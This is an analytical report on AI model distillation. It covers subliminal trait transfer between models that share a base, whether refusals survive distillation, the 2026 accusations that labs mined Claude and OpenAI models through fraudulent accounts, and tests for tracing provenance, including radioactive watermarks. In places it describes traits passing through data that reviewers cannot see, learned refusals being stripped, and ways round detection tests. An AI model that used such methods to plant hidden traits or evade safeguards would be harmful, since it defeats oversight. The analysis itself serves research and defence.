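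For a model with many weights, let $\delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that turns a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One small training step that reduces the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

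$$s = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta$$

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with $\delta$:

$$s \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, whatever the prompts were about, so to this approximation the student's weights move partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never away from it. The theorem covers only a single small step, so it doesn't guarantee that a trait will survive a full training run on sampled text.

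The proof also shows why the shared starting point matters. In another company's model, the weight that determines the next number might have nothing to do with cats, or might lower the model's preference for them. Cloud and colleagues found that traits mostly did not pass between models built on different base models.

Even with a shared base, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

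$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A rank-8 correction to a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the full matrix.

The researchers generated 10,000 number lists for each dataset and asked each student about its favourite animal 5,000 times. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher with a preference for wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

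The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. The student at rank 32 had trained with a prompt identifying it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers left out that prompt in the test, the share of wolf answers dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found the effect in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1.

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper may be slightly too strong, because they couldn't check whether LoRA was responsible for Cloud and colleagues' most reliable results. Those results came from OpenAI's models, which were fine-tuned through a service whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose.

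Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern for a provider whose rival has its own base model. It would matter more if both companies had built on the same open model, or if a developer trained a new model on the outputs of an older one with the same base. In those cases, someone could read every transcript and still miss a trait that the student acquired. So far, though, the demonstrations in open models mostly involve preferences for particular animals, with noisier results for trees and bands.

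### Whether safeguards transfer

OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum both warn that adversarial distillation can give a second model advanced abilities without the safeguards that govern their use in the original. Whether this is true depends on which safeguards they mean.

No experiment is needed to show that some safeguards don't transfer to a student model. The provider's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers, so the student can't acquire them by training on text.

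A student model can learn refusals from its teacher like any other behaviour. Gudibande and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving their students prompts that tend to draw out toxic language and scoring the responses automatically. Students trained on more ChatGPT text produced less toxic outputs, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. The researchers considered this a benefit of imitation, since a developer could get a better-behaved model without paying people to write the training examples.

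In the one experiment here that measured it directly, a safeguard transferred, at least in part. But those student models had trained on a broad mixture of conversations, in which ChatGPT sometimes refused. A company that wants a model to program better sends programming tasks and gets few refusals back. It can delete those few, because they are useless as examples of programming. Avoiding toxic language is also very different from refusing to help with a cyberattack when someone is trying hard to get that help.

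OpenAI's experiment addresses the other half of the claim, that dangerous abilities can transfer through harmless work. The teacher model worked on programming and defence tasks, and the tests measured the student's cybersecurity skill. If a student can gain that skill from answers to legitimate requests, a provider can't prevent the transfer just by having its model refuse harmful requests. But the tests don't measure whether the student would refuse a criminal's request.

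Researchers could measure that by counting how often a student refuses a fixed set of harmful requests before and after distillation. They would also need a control student trained on similar text from another source, because further training might weaken refusals no matter who wrote the text. A third student, trained on the teacher's outputs with the refusals left in, would show how much the rival's choice of data matters. Without these comparisons, the claim that safeguards don't transfer is more a plausible prediction about what rivals will do with the data than a finding about distillation.

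In practice, the student's owner decides whether it refuses harmful requests. The owner can train refusals into the student, as most developers do with their own models, or remove any it learned, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. A provider has good reason to worry that a distilled model will lack safeguards, but the same worry applies to any capable model whose owner doesn't want them.

### From small students to frontier models

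Academic experiments can isolate a single cause because researchers can repeat the same training with one thing changed. If a small student model learns from reconstructed reasoning traces, hiding the real traces hasn't made the answers useless for training. Showing this doesn't require a large student.

The size of the gain is much harder to extrapolate to a rival's model. That model may gain less because it can already do most of what a small student learns from its teacher. But it may also gain more, because a stronger student can learn things from the same text that a weaker one can't follow. In the Natural Questions experiment, the targeted examples raised the 7-billion-weight model's score by 5 points and the 13-billion-weight model's by 7. This weakly suggests that stronger students gain more, but it isn't enough to predict the gain for a model a hundred times larger.

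Zhang and colleagues also used far less data, at most 25,000 exchanges, compared with the more than 16 million that Anthropic counted in the campaigns it disclosed. Scores in the experiment were still rising at 15,000 exchanges, so it doesn't show where the gains would level off.

Most of these experiments use mathematics because a computer can easily check the answers. That leaves little evidence about tasks in which a model works for hours with tools, which are a large part of what companies now sell frontier models to do. Results can also depend on which model is tested. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been through training aimed at MATH500, which would explain why so many kinds of fine-tuning made it worse. Javaheri and colleagues warn that some results about reinforcement learning hold for certain Qwen models but not for other families, so they used a Llama student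 for part of their work.

Companies also train in more stages than academics can afford. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek has described three rounds of distillation followed by reinforcement learning, in which each improved model generated better data for the next. A small advantage from a closed teacher could grow with each round, or it could vanish as the company's own data improved. Researchers can't tell which happens by training a student for a single round.

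Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has made a rare comment on distillation at full scale. Post-training covers the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. In a December 2026 speech reported in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), Zhu said that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data during post-training quickly makes a model much more capable. That is over ten thousand times as much text as Gudibande's students had. Zhu was explaining why ByteDance chooses not to distil and gave no measurements, so this is an informed opinion from someone with an interest in promoting the company's reputation.

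Zhu's main objection was that distilled data improves a model so much that the team can no longer judge the rest of its work, such as whether the pretraining was good or bad. If that is right, a company that distils a rival's model may not know how much it gained unless it also trains a model without the distilled data.

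## What providers' records show and what they leave open

A company that distils another company's model may not know how much it gained, and that model's provider knows even less. The provider does have records of the requests, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic used such records to make public accusations in 2026. The accusations tend to combine three claims: that someone sent a large number of suspicious requests, that a particular company sent them, and that the company's model improved as a result. The records are good evidence that the requests arrived and often fair evidence of who sent them, but they contain very little information about the accused company's model.

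### What a provider can see

For each request, a provider can normally see the account, the payment method, the network address, technical details of the customer's software, the prompt and the whole output, including any reasoning hidden from the customer. If 300 accounts are opened in the same week, paid for with the same four cards and used in turn to send programming tasks in the same format, they almost certainly belong to one operation, even though each account's requests may look ordinary and every task may be harmless.

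A provider sees less when requests come through an intermediary. Some Chinese companies used aggregators, which pass requests on to many providers and automatically obscure details about the user, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. Providers can try to collect more data, but customers may object. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) recounts that Anthropic put hidden code in its programming tool Claude Code to track users' locations and withdrew the code after privacy complaints.

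The provider's record ends when the response leaves its servers. The customer might train a model on the response, use it to test a model, show it to someone or delete it, and the logs would look the same. The provider also can't see the customer's other training data, so it can't work out the counterfactual uplift, the part of the student's performance that depended on the teacher.

A customer's prompts can sometimes show a provider what the customer intends to do with the outputs. The Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). In the same report, Anthropic states that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into training data for three versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows this, but Alibaba also used Claude to develop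 its internal systems for building models, and those requests may have contained the evidence.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

The disclosures began in February. Google reported that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

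Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, the White House accused China, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In late June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, which it said had created 25,000 accounts, according to *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей* on the Russian site vc.ru.

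Anthropic's September report contained much larger numbers. OpenAI described a campaign against its own models on the last day of that month.

| Disclosure | Company accused | Traffic counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Unspecified | Over 100,000 requests | One campaign |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Not stated |
| | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
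| | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 requests | 24 and 25 July |

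The five September totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February figure. Distillation probably increased, but the comparison can't show by how much, because Anthropic counted different companies over different periods and had improved its detection in the meantime.

The providers also counted different things. OpenAI's 16,000 requests are only those that matched a particular pattern for extracting hidden reasoning, and OpenAI said that they had not necessarily succeeded. Anthropic's totals cover much more than attempts to extract reasoning. For example, it attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, and said that Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba's count at Anthropic is nearly ten thousand times Moonshot's at OpenAI, but that ratio doesn't measure how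 much more Alibaba took.

Some of the traffic began with people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own. DeepSeek chose customers who were using certain programming tools. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Had it kept up that rate from May to July, relaying would still account for only about 2.8 million of its 23 million exchanges. Xiaomi instead answered its customers with its own models, saved the conversations and later ran them through Claude to produce training data.

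These totals don't count bought transcripts as the buyer's traffic. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller offering access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it infers that the purpose was to collect conversations. Anthropic's September report gives no count for either company. A provider's total can therefore leave out outputs that a rival trained on and include others that the rival never used.

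### Linking the requests to a company

An investigator has to show that a group of accounts belongs together, and then that a particular company controls the group. Anthropic says the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. That suggests a single operator but doesn't identify it. To identify operators, Anthropic used request metadata, which it says it traced to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other providers had seen the same operators on their own systems.

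If Anthropic has described this evidence accurately, it is fairly strong. A stranger could copy a company's style of prompt, but would find it hard to produce both metadata matching several of its employees and traffic that follows its release schedule. Anthropic states "high confidence" in its February and September attributions, which is a judgement about the evidence rather than a measured error rate.

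Shared resellers make it harder to tell how much of the traffic belonged to each company. A reseller may run thousands of accounts and send requests from several customers through each. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in some of the accounts it associated with Alibaba. In another case, a network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Banning all of these accounts may be justified because they all broke the rules, but the number of accounts is weak evidence of how many people were collecting training data.

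Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, makes a related point in Thorbecke's article. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so students, professors and others there who want to try it may turn to a reseller. Qian thinks the idea that all these accounts serve systematic distillation is probably overblown. This is a good reason to distrust account totals as a measure of distillation, but a weaker objection to the cases in which Anthropic says it traced requests to a company's own staff.

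OpenAI made a weaker attribution. It was unsure whether everyone involved worked for the same actor, and linked only a core cluster to "individuals associated with Moonshot AI", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It found related prompts from more than 15,000 users but, as Tom's Hardware notes, didn't say how many had links to Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's post contained no technical evidence for the attribution and that the company declined to share more "for security reasons".

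Providers have legitimate reasons to withhold such evidence. Logs contain customers' private data, and publishing the signs that exposed one operation would help the next avoid detection. Still, the public has to take the provider's word for the attribution, and the provider competes with the company it accuses. An independent auditor could examine the logs in confidence and report whether they support the attribution.

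### Sixteen million exchanges in tokens

People often treat the number of exchanges as a measure of what a rival gained. To see how far the number goes, it helps to convert it into training data:

$$D = N \times t \times k$$

Here $D$ is the number of distilled tokens in the training set, $N$ is the number of exchanges, $t$ is the average number of new, readable tokens the teacher writes in each, and $k$ is the share of those tokens that the company keeps. The provider knows $N$ and can calculate $t$ from its logs, but it doesn't know $k$.

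If Claude wrote 1,000 new tokens per exchange, roughly a page and a half of text, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion new tokens. That is two and a half times the estimated size of the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on written examples.

Nathan Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens, which CNAS cites, implies a much higher average of roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Both averages could be right if they count different things. When a model works through a programming task in several steps, the customer's software normally sends the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose that a task takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The number of tokens processed over the whole task is

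$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 210{,}000$$

That is 10,500 tokens per exchange, although only 20,000 tokens in the whole task were new. At this average, 16 million exchanges would involve 168 billion tokens, which is within Lambert's range, but only 16 billion would be new. Lambert may have reached his figure another way. The example shows only that a token count can vary tenfold depending on whether it includes repeated text.

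The share the company kept matters even more. It had 16 billion tokens if it kept everything, but about 270 million if it kept only one example in 59, as Muennighoff and colleagues did for s1.

The companies' shares of the February total also differ widely. On the same assumption of 1,000 tokens, MiniMax received 13 billion, Moonshot 3.4 billion and DeepSeek 150 million. DeepSeek's share is under 1% of the total and happens to equal the size of the largest dataset in a 2023 experiment by Gudibande and colleagues, in which the student models mostly learned ChatGPT's style. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, for use in reinforcement learning, and a token count understates the value of those grades.

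The conversion to tokens rules out the defence that the campaigns were too small to matter. MiniMax could have assembled a large fine-tuning dataset from Claude's outputs even if it had thrown most of them away. But the number of tokens doesn't show that the campaigns produced a large improvement. Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance described rapid gains from a few trillion distilled tokens. Sixteen billion is less than 1% of even two trillion. At the same 1,000 tokens per exchange, the September total of 190 million exchanges is less than a tenth of two trillion.

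### Evidence that a model improved

The companies' behaviour is some evidence that they found the outputs useful. Anthropic detected MiniMax's first campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and when Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

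The cost of the exchanges gives a rough idea of how much Alibaba valued them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov paid about $173 for 10,000 exchanges with GPT-5.4 mini, so 151 million exchanges at that price would cost about $2.6 million. Alibaba was using Claude Opus, which costs a good deal more per token, although stolen payment cards or shared subscriptions could make it cheaper. Effort and spending on this scale suggest that Alibaba expected a benefit, though companies do misjudge such things.

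Providers can also run their own experiments. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This makes it more likely that the rivals' models improved. But Anthropic gives no scores and doesn't say how well its student model could have done with other data, so nobody can use the finding to estimate how much Qwen gained.

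Dates alone can sometimes settle whether a batch of outputs contributed to a model. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to develop Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. OpenAI saw only a low volume of requests at the start of July, and the spike of 16,000 came on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after the release. Outputs from the spike can't have helped train the released version of K3, though they could have helped train a later model.

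The 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot are a better candidate, because they began in May. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by month, so it is unclear how many came before K3's release. Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 through distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial and Anthropic's figures don't necessarily conflict, because Moonshot could have used the outputs only for testing or for a small part of K3's training.

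The newest allegations have less public support. The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the report relies on unnamed sources and that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data. The Information describes its sources as people with direct knowledge of the training. Such people could in principle know the very things a provider's logs don't show, but outsiders can't tell who they are or what they saw.

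### The joint advisory

The three agencies' September advisory goes further than the companies did. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) and lists the American models that several of them targeted. The agencies say the six companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and say it made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

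Government agencies may have intelligence about what happened inside these companies, which would fill the largest gap in the providers' evidence. The advisory is therefore worth taking seriously, but several of its details are inconsistent with each other.

The clearest problem is with the agencies' claim that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September. DeepSeek can't have collected outputs from either model by mid-2025, at least not through a public API.

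R1 makes the problem worse. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, before most of the models on the list existed. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest of the four Claude models listed, came out a month after R1. Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time. (The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI never used. The agencies may mean the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.)

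The most likely explanation is careless wording. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have listed every American model it used over a longer period and given the wrong end date. If so, DeepSeek may well have distilled all twelve, but the list doesn't help explain the original R1, which first made American companies and officials worry about Chinese competition.

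The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September report doesn't describe this. It says Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus, and that only one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which tried to learn cybersecurity skills from the model but gave up because its safeguards interfered. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish, but the two accounts don't confirm each other.

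The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Anyone can run it and train on its outputs without an OpenAI account. Distilling it may have helped Moonshot, but it isn't the covert extraction from a closed model that the advisory is about.

The agencies' broadest conclusion, that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work, has the weakest support. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies made a serious effort to collect outputs. It doesn't show how much they gained from those outputs compared with their own pretraining, reinforcement learning and engineering, because the agencies would also need to measure the gains from that other work.

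The agencies have a stronger case when they call the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted as V3's training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If DeepSeek did use such data, a competitor that had to produce data of the same quality by itself would need a larger budget, though the agencies don't say how much larger. They also recommend altering responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training, which makes it important to identify the right accounts.

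### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chinese officials have mostly disputed the importance of distillation and the motives of the accusers. According to vc.ru, Liu Bin of the foreign ministry said that "some countries" put too much emphasis on distillation, which he called wrong and unproductive. The Chinese government has also rejected the allegations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai objected that American companies were describing a widely accepted industry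 technique as theft and a threat to national security.

Americans have described distillation as normal, too. Thorbecke notes that Elon Musk told a federal court in 2026 that it was "standard practice" in the industry. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines used other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. These examples make it harder to present distillation as something only Chinese companies do, but they don't address the more specific complaint about fraudulent accounts and stolen payment cards. Using a Kimi model requires neither, because Moonshot publishes the weights.

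The dispute matters for American policy because it bears on whether restrictions on selling advanced chips to China work. When DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025 after using comparatively little computing power, many people took it as evidence that the restrictions had failed. Anthropic argues the opposite in its February post, saying that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. If both claims are true, the progress doesn't show that China can do without the chips, but Anthropic's logs can't establish that distillation explains a large share of it. Anthropic has long supported the restrictions, and it also benefits if customers believe that cheap Chinese models depend on its own.

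Distillation probably explains only part of the progress. A company needs a strong model before it can learn much from another model's outputs, and it can't get that strong model from the exchanges. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to vc.ru, so Moonshot needed the computing power, data and engineering skill to train a very large model. The need for a strong starting model agrees with what Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 with much smaller student models.

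Zhu says that ByteDance chooses not to distil. If that is true, and its models keep up with those of companies that do, then distillation isn't necessary for a Chinese company to compete. But outsiders can't verify that ByteDance avoids distillation, or how much Moonshot relies on it.

The total effect could still be larger than any one company's gain if, as CNAS warns, improvements spread through published models and carry over from one generation to the next.

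The same process makes the gain harder to attribute. By the third or fourth generation, the training data reflects the company's own reinforcement learning, its choice of examples and whatever it took from other open models, some of them American. Anthropic could have a complete record of the first million exchanges and still not know how much of the latest model's ability came from them.

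## Telling whether one model was trained on another's outputs

A provider's logs cover only its own servers, so evidence that a rival trained on the provider's outputs has to come from the rival's model. If Anthropic tests a new model and finds a connection with Claude, there are three possible explanations. The model's weights could derive from Claude's, which would point to theft because Claude's weights are secret. Its developer could have trained it on Claude's outputs, which would point to distillation. Or it could only resemble Claude, which may be innocent, since two chatbots that learned from the same web pages have a lot in common.

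The stronger provenance tests start from a null hypothesis, which is an innocent account of the suspect model that the evidence might contradict. They produce a p-value, the chance of seeing evidence at least this strong if that account were true, so a p-value of 0.001 means one chance in a thousand. What a developer can conclude depends on which innocent account is tested. One might be that the two models' weights are unrelated, and another that the suspect never learned from the developer's text. Evidence against one of these isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

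### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning leaves much of a model's original structure in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a test that requires both models' weight files. The test relies on the order of the neurons in a layer. Reordering the neurons along with their connections would not change the model's output, and their order in a finished model depends on the random numbers that training started from. If two developers started from separate random numbers, the third neuron in one model has no special relation to the third neuron in the other. Fine-tuning changes the neurons but keeps them in the same order.

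The test pairs up the most similar neurons in the two models and measures how well the pairs preserve the neurons' original order. If a layer had only ten neurons, two unrelated models would match perfectly by chance about once in 3.6 million comparisons. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which makes a perfect match by chance far less likely.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2.

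Reordering the neurons after fine-tuning would defeat this test, so the researchers designed another that first matches up the neurons by their activations. It also works on models of different sizes, and the researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The test's results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models, though they aren't exact p-values.

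A common ancestor can explain a small p-value in the original test. If two companies each fine-tune Llama, their weights are related although neither company copied the other. Shared web data can't explain a small p-value, because the test is valid whatever text the two models learned from.

Comparing two models' weights usually can't detect distillation. If a rival trains its own base model on Claude's answers, the order of the neurons still comes from the rival's own random initialization. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student as independent of its teacher. A negative result can therefore help clear a company of stealing weights, but not of distillation. If the teacher and student share a base model, the test comes out positive, but it would have done so before the distillation too.

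A company that ran a stolen model would probably offer it only through an API, so nobody else could compare its weights with the original's. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for this situation that requires the original model's logits but only text from the suspect. The test is designed to find models that are identical or derived from one another, so it too mainly targets copied weights.

### Names and habits of style

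Some chatbots identify themselves as another company's product. This is weak evidence of copying, though people often take it as proof. A model that learned from chatbot answers posted online may repeat "I am ChatGPT" even if nobody distilled ChatGPT. The answer may also be true, if the company running the chatbot relays its customers' requests to another company's model, as Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot did with Claude.

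A model giving its own name is equally weak evidence that it was not distilled, since its developer can delete sentences that name the other model from the training data or put the right name in the system prompt. For usable evidence, an investigator would have to count how often the suspected model gives the wrong name and compare that rate with the rate for models whose developers are known not to have distilled. Such models are hard to find and verify.

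Similar style seems like better evidence because it is harder to remove, but two ways of measuring it did not reliably identify a model's teacher in *Who Taught You That?* (2025). Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text from one of five open teachers, then tried to identify the teacher from the student's writing. Used alone, scores for similarity in word use did about as well as guessing. On one set of science questions, a student of Llama-3-8B wrote text that was slightly closer to the output of two other teachers than to that of its own. Measuring how probable each teacher found the student's text wasn't reliable either.

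Grammar revealed more. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old dog barked" became article, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns and trained a simple classifier on them. It named the right teacher in 51% to 71% of cases, depending on the task, whereas guessing would have been right 20% of the time. (These figures come from the paper's main results table. Its text gives slightly lower ones for several tasks.)

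That accuracy is well above chance but far too low for a public accusation. The classifier also has to choose one of the five teachers, so it would pick one even for a student that had learned from none of them. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that teachers trained on the same data may leave similar marks.

A student may also have sounded like its teacher before it saw the teacher's text. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how likely each sentence in a distilled model's output was under the teacher and under the student before distillation. Some sentences were already likely under both, and distillation didn't make them likelier. An outside investigator usually can't make this comparison, because only the rival has the earlier version of the student.

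Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train two groups of "shadow" models, one on the teacher's reasoning traces and one only on the correct answers. The second group provides the missing comparison with innocent models. They then measure how well the suspect predicts the teacher's traces and compare its score with the shadow models' scores. With a Qwen teacher and small Llama suspects, the test caught every distilled model at a false-positive rate of 2%.

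The null hypothesis is that the suspect model was trained independently, but the innocent shadows represent only one kind of independent training. A company might have trained its model on reasoning traces from a different teacher, with permission from that teacher's developer. Such a model could predict any teacher's traces better than a model trained only on answers, and the test might wrongly flag it. Shadows trained on other teachers' traces would show how often this happens.

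### The order of the training data

Even the best comparison of models' behaviour can mislead. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. They looked instead for evidence that only one training run could have produced.

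A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped clean and written on again, with the old text faintly visible. Language models also retain faint traces of what they learned early, but they remember later documents better. A model therefore tends to give slightly higher probabilities to documents that came late in its training, and its fine-tuned descendants keep this tendency. If $x_i$ is a training document, $t_i$ its position in the order and $p$ the suspect's probability for it, the test computes

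$$\phi = \rho\big(\{\log p(x_i)\},\ \{t_i\}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the documents in the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

This test accounts for shared web data. Another developer may have trained on the same documents, but if the original developer shuffled them at random, how well the other model memorized each document should not correlate with that order. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original, randomly shuffled training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was about one in a hundred million or lower.

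The investigator needs the order of the original model's training documents, which its developer has, and the probabilities the suspect model assigns to those documents, which few APIs return. The investigator can instead estimate the probabilities from sampled answers, but this costs more.

Another version of the test needs only text from the suspect. The developer repeats the last part of its training, for instance the last 1%, on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than it fits the retrained copies. A few hundred tokens are enough. A version without retraining takes less compute but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

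Since the model's text carries traces of its training order, a student trained on that text might pick them up. But the researchers queried fine-tuned versions of the original models, so their results don't show whether enough of the trace would survive distillation to detect.

### Watermarks that pass to students

All these methods rely on unintentional traces. Training on unwatermarked model text is difficult to detect in the most realistic conditions, according to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024). A provider can improve its chances of detecting this training by watermarking its model's text before releasing it.

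In one common text watermarking scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens together divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before it draws the next token. In the earlier tea example, the model might continue with "cup" or "mug". "Mug" might be green after "poured the tea into a" and red after other words, so a reader sees no pattern. Someone with the key can work out which tokens were green and count them.

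Text that was written without the key is green about half the time. If $G$ of $n$ tokens are green, the excess in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

Suppose that 52% of the tokens are green. In a passage of 100 tokens, $z$ is 0.4, and a share at least this high would occur by chance about one time in three. In 10,000 tokens, $z$ is 4, and it would occur by chance about one time in 30,000.

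A student model that trains on enough of this text learns a slight preference for green tokens, so its own writing contains more of them than chance would produce. Sander and colleagues call such a watermark radioactive. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the same work, a statistical test can detect training on watermarked instructions with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

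Detection is easier when investigators have the suspect model's weights. They can feed the model a text, look at its first choice for the next token at every position and count how many of those choices are green, as *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains. This test runs the suspect model instead of comparing its weights with the teacher's, so it can detect distillation where the method of Zhu and colleagues can't. Through an API, investigators have only the text that the model generates.

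A watermark can rule out most innocent explanations for why two models write in a similar style. Training on ordinary web pages, sharing a base model or learning from another company's teacher model can't produce a bias in word choice that depends on a secret key, unless those sources contained watermarked text.

### Watermark basins

Until recently, the only watermark test for a suspect model behind an API counted tokens. That test relies on the same combinations of preceding tokens recurring. When the watermark uses more preceding tokens, each combination recurs less often and the test loses most of its power. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) looks for the watermark's effect on a student model's weights, then describes a way to detect that effect from text.

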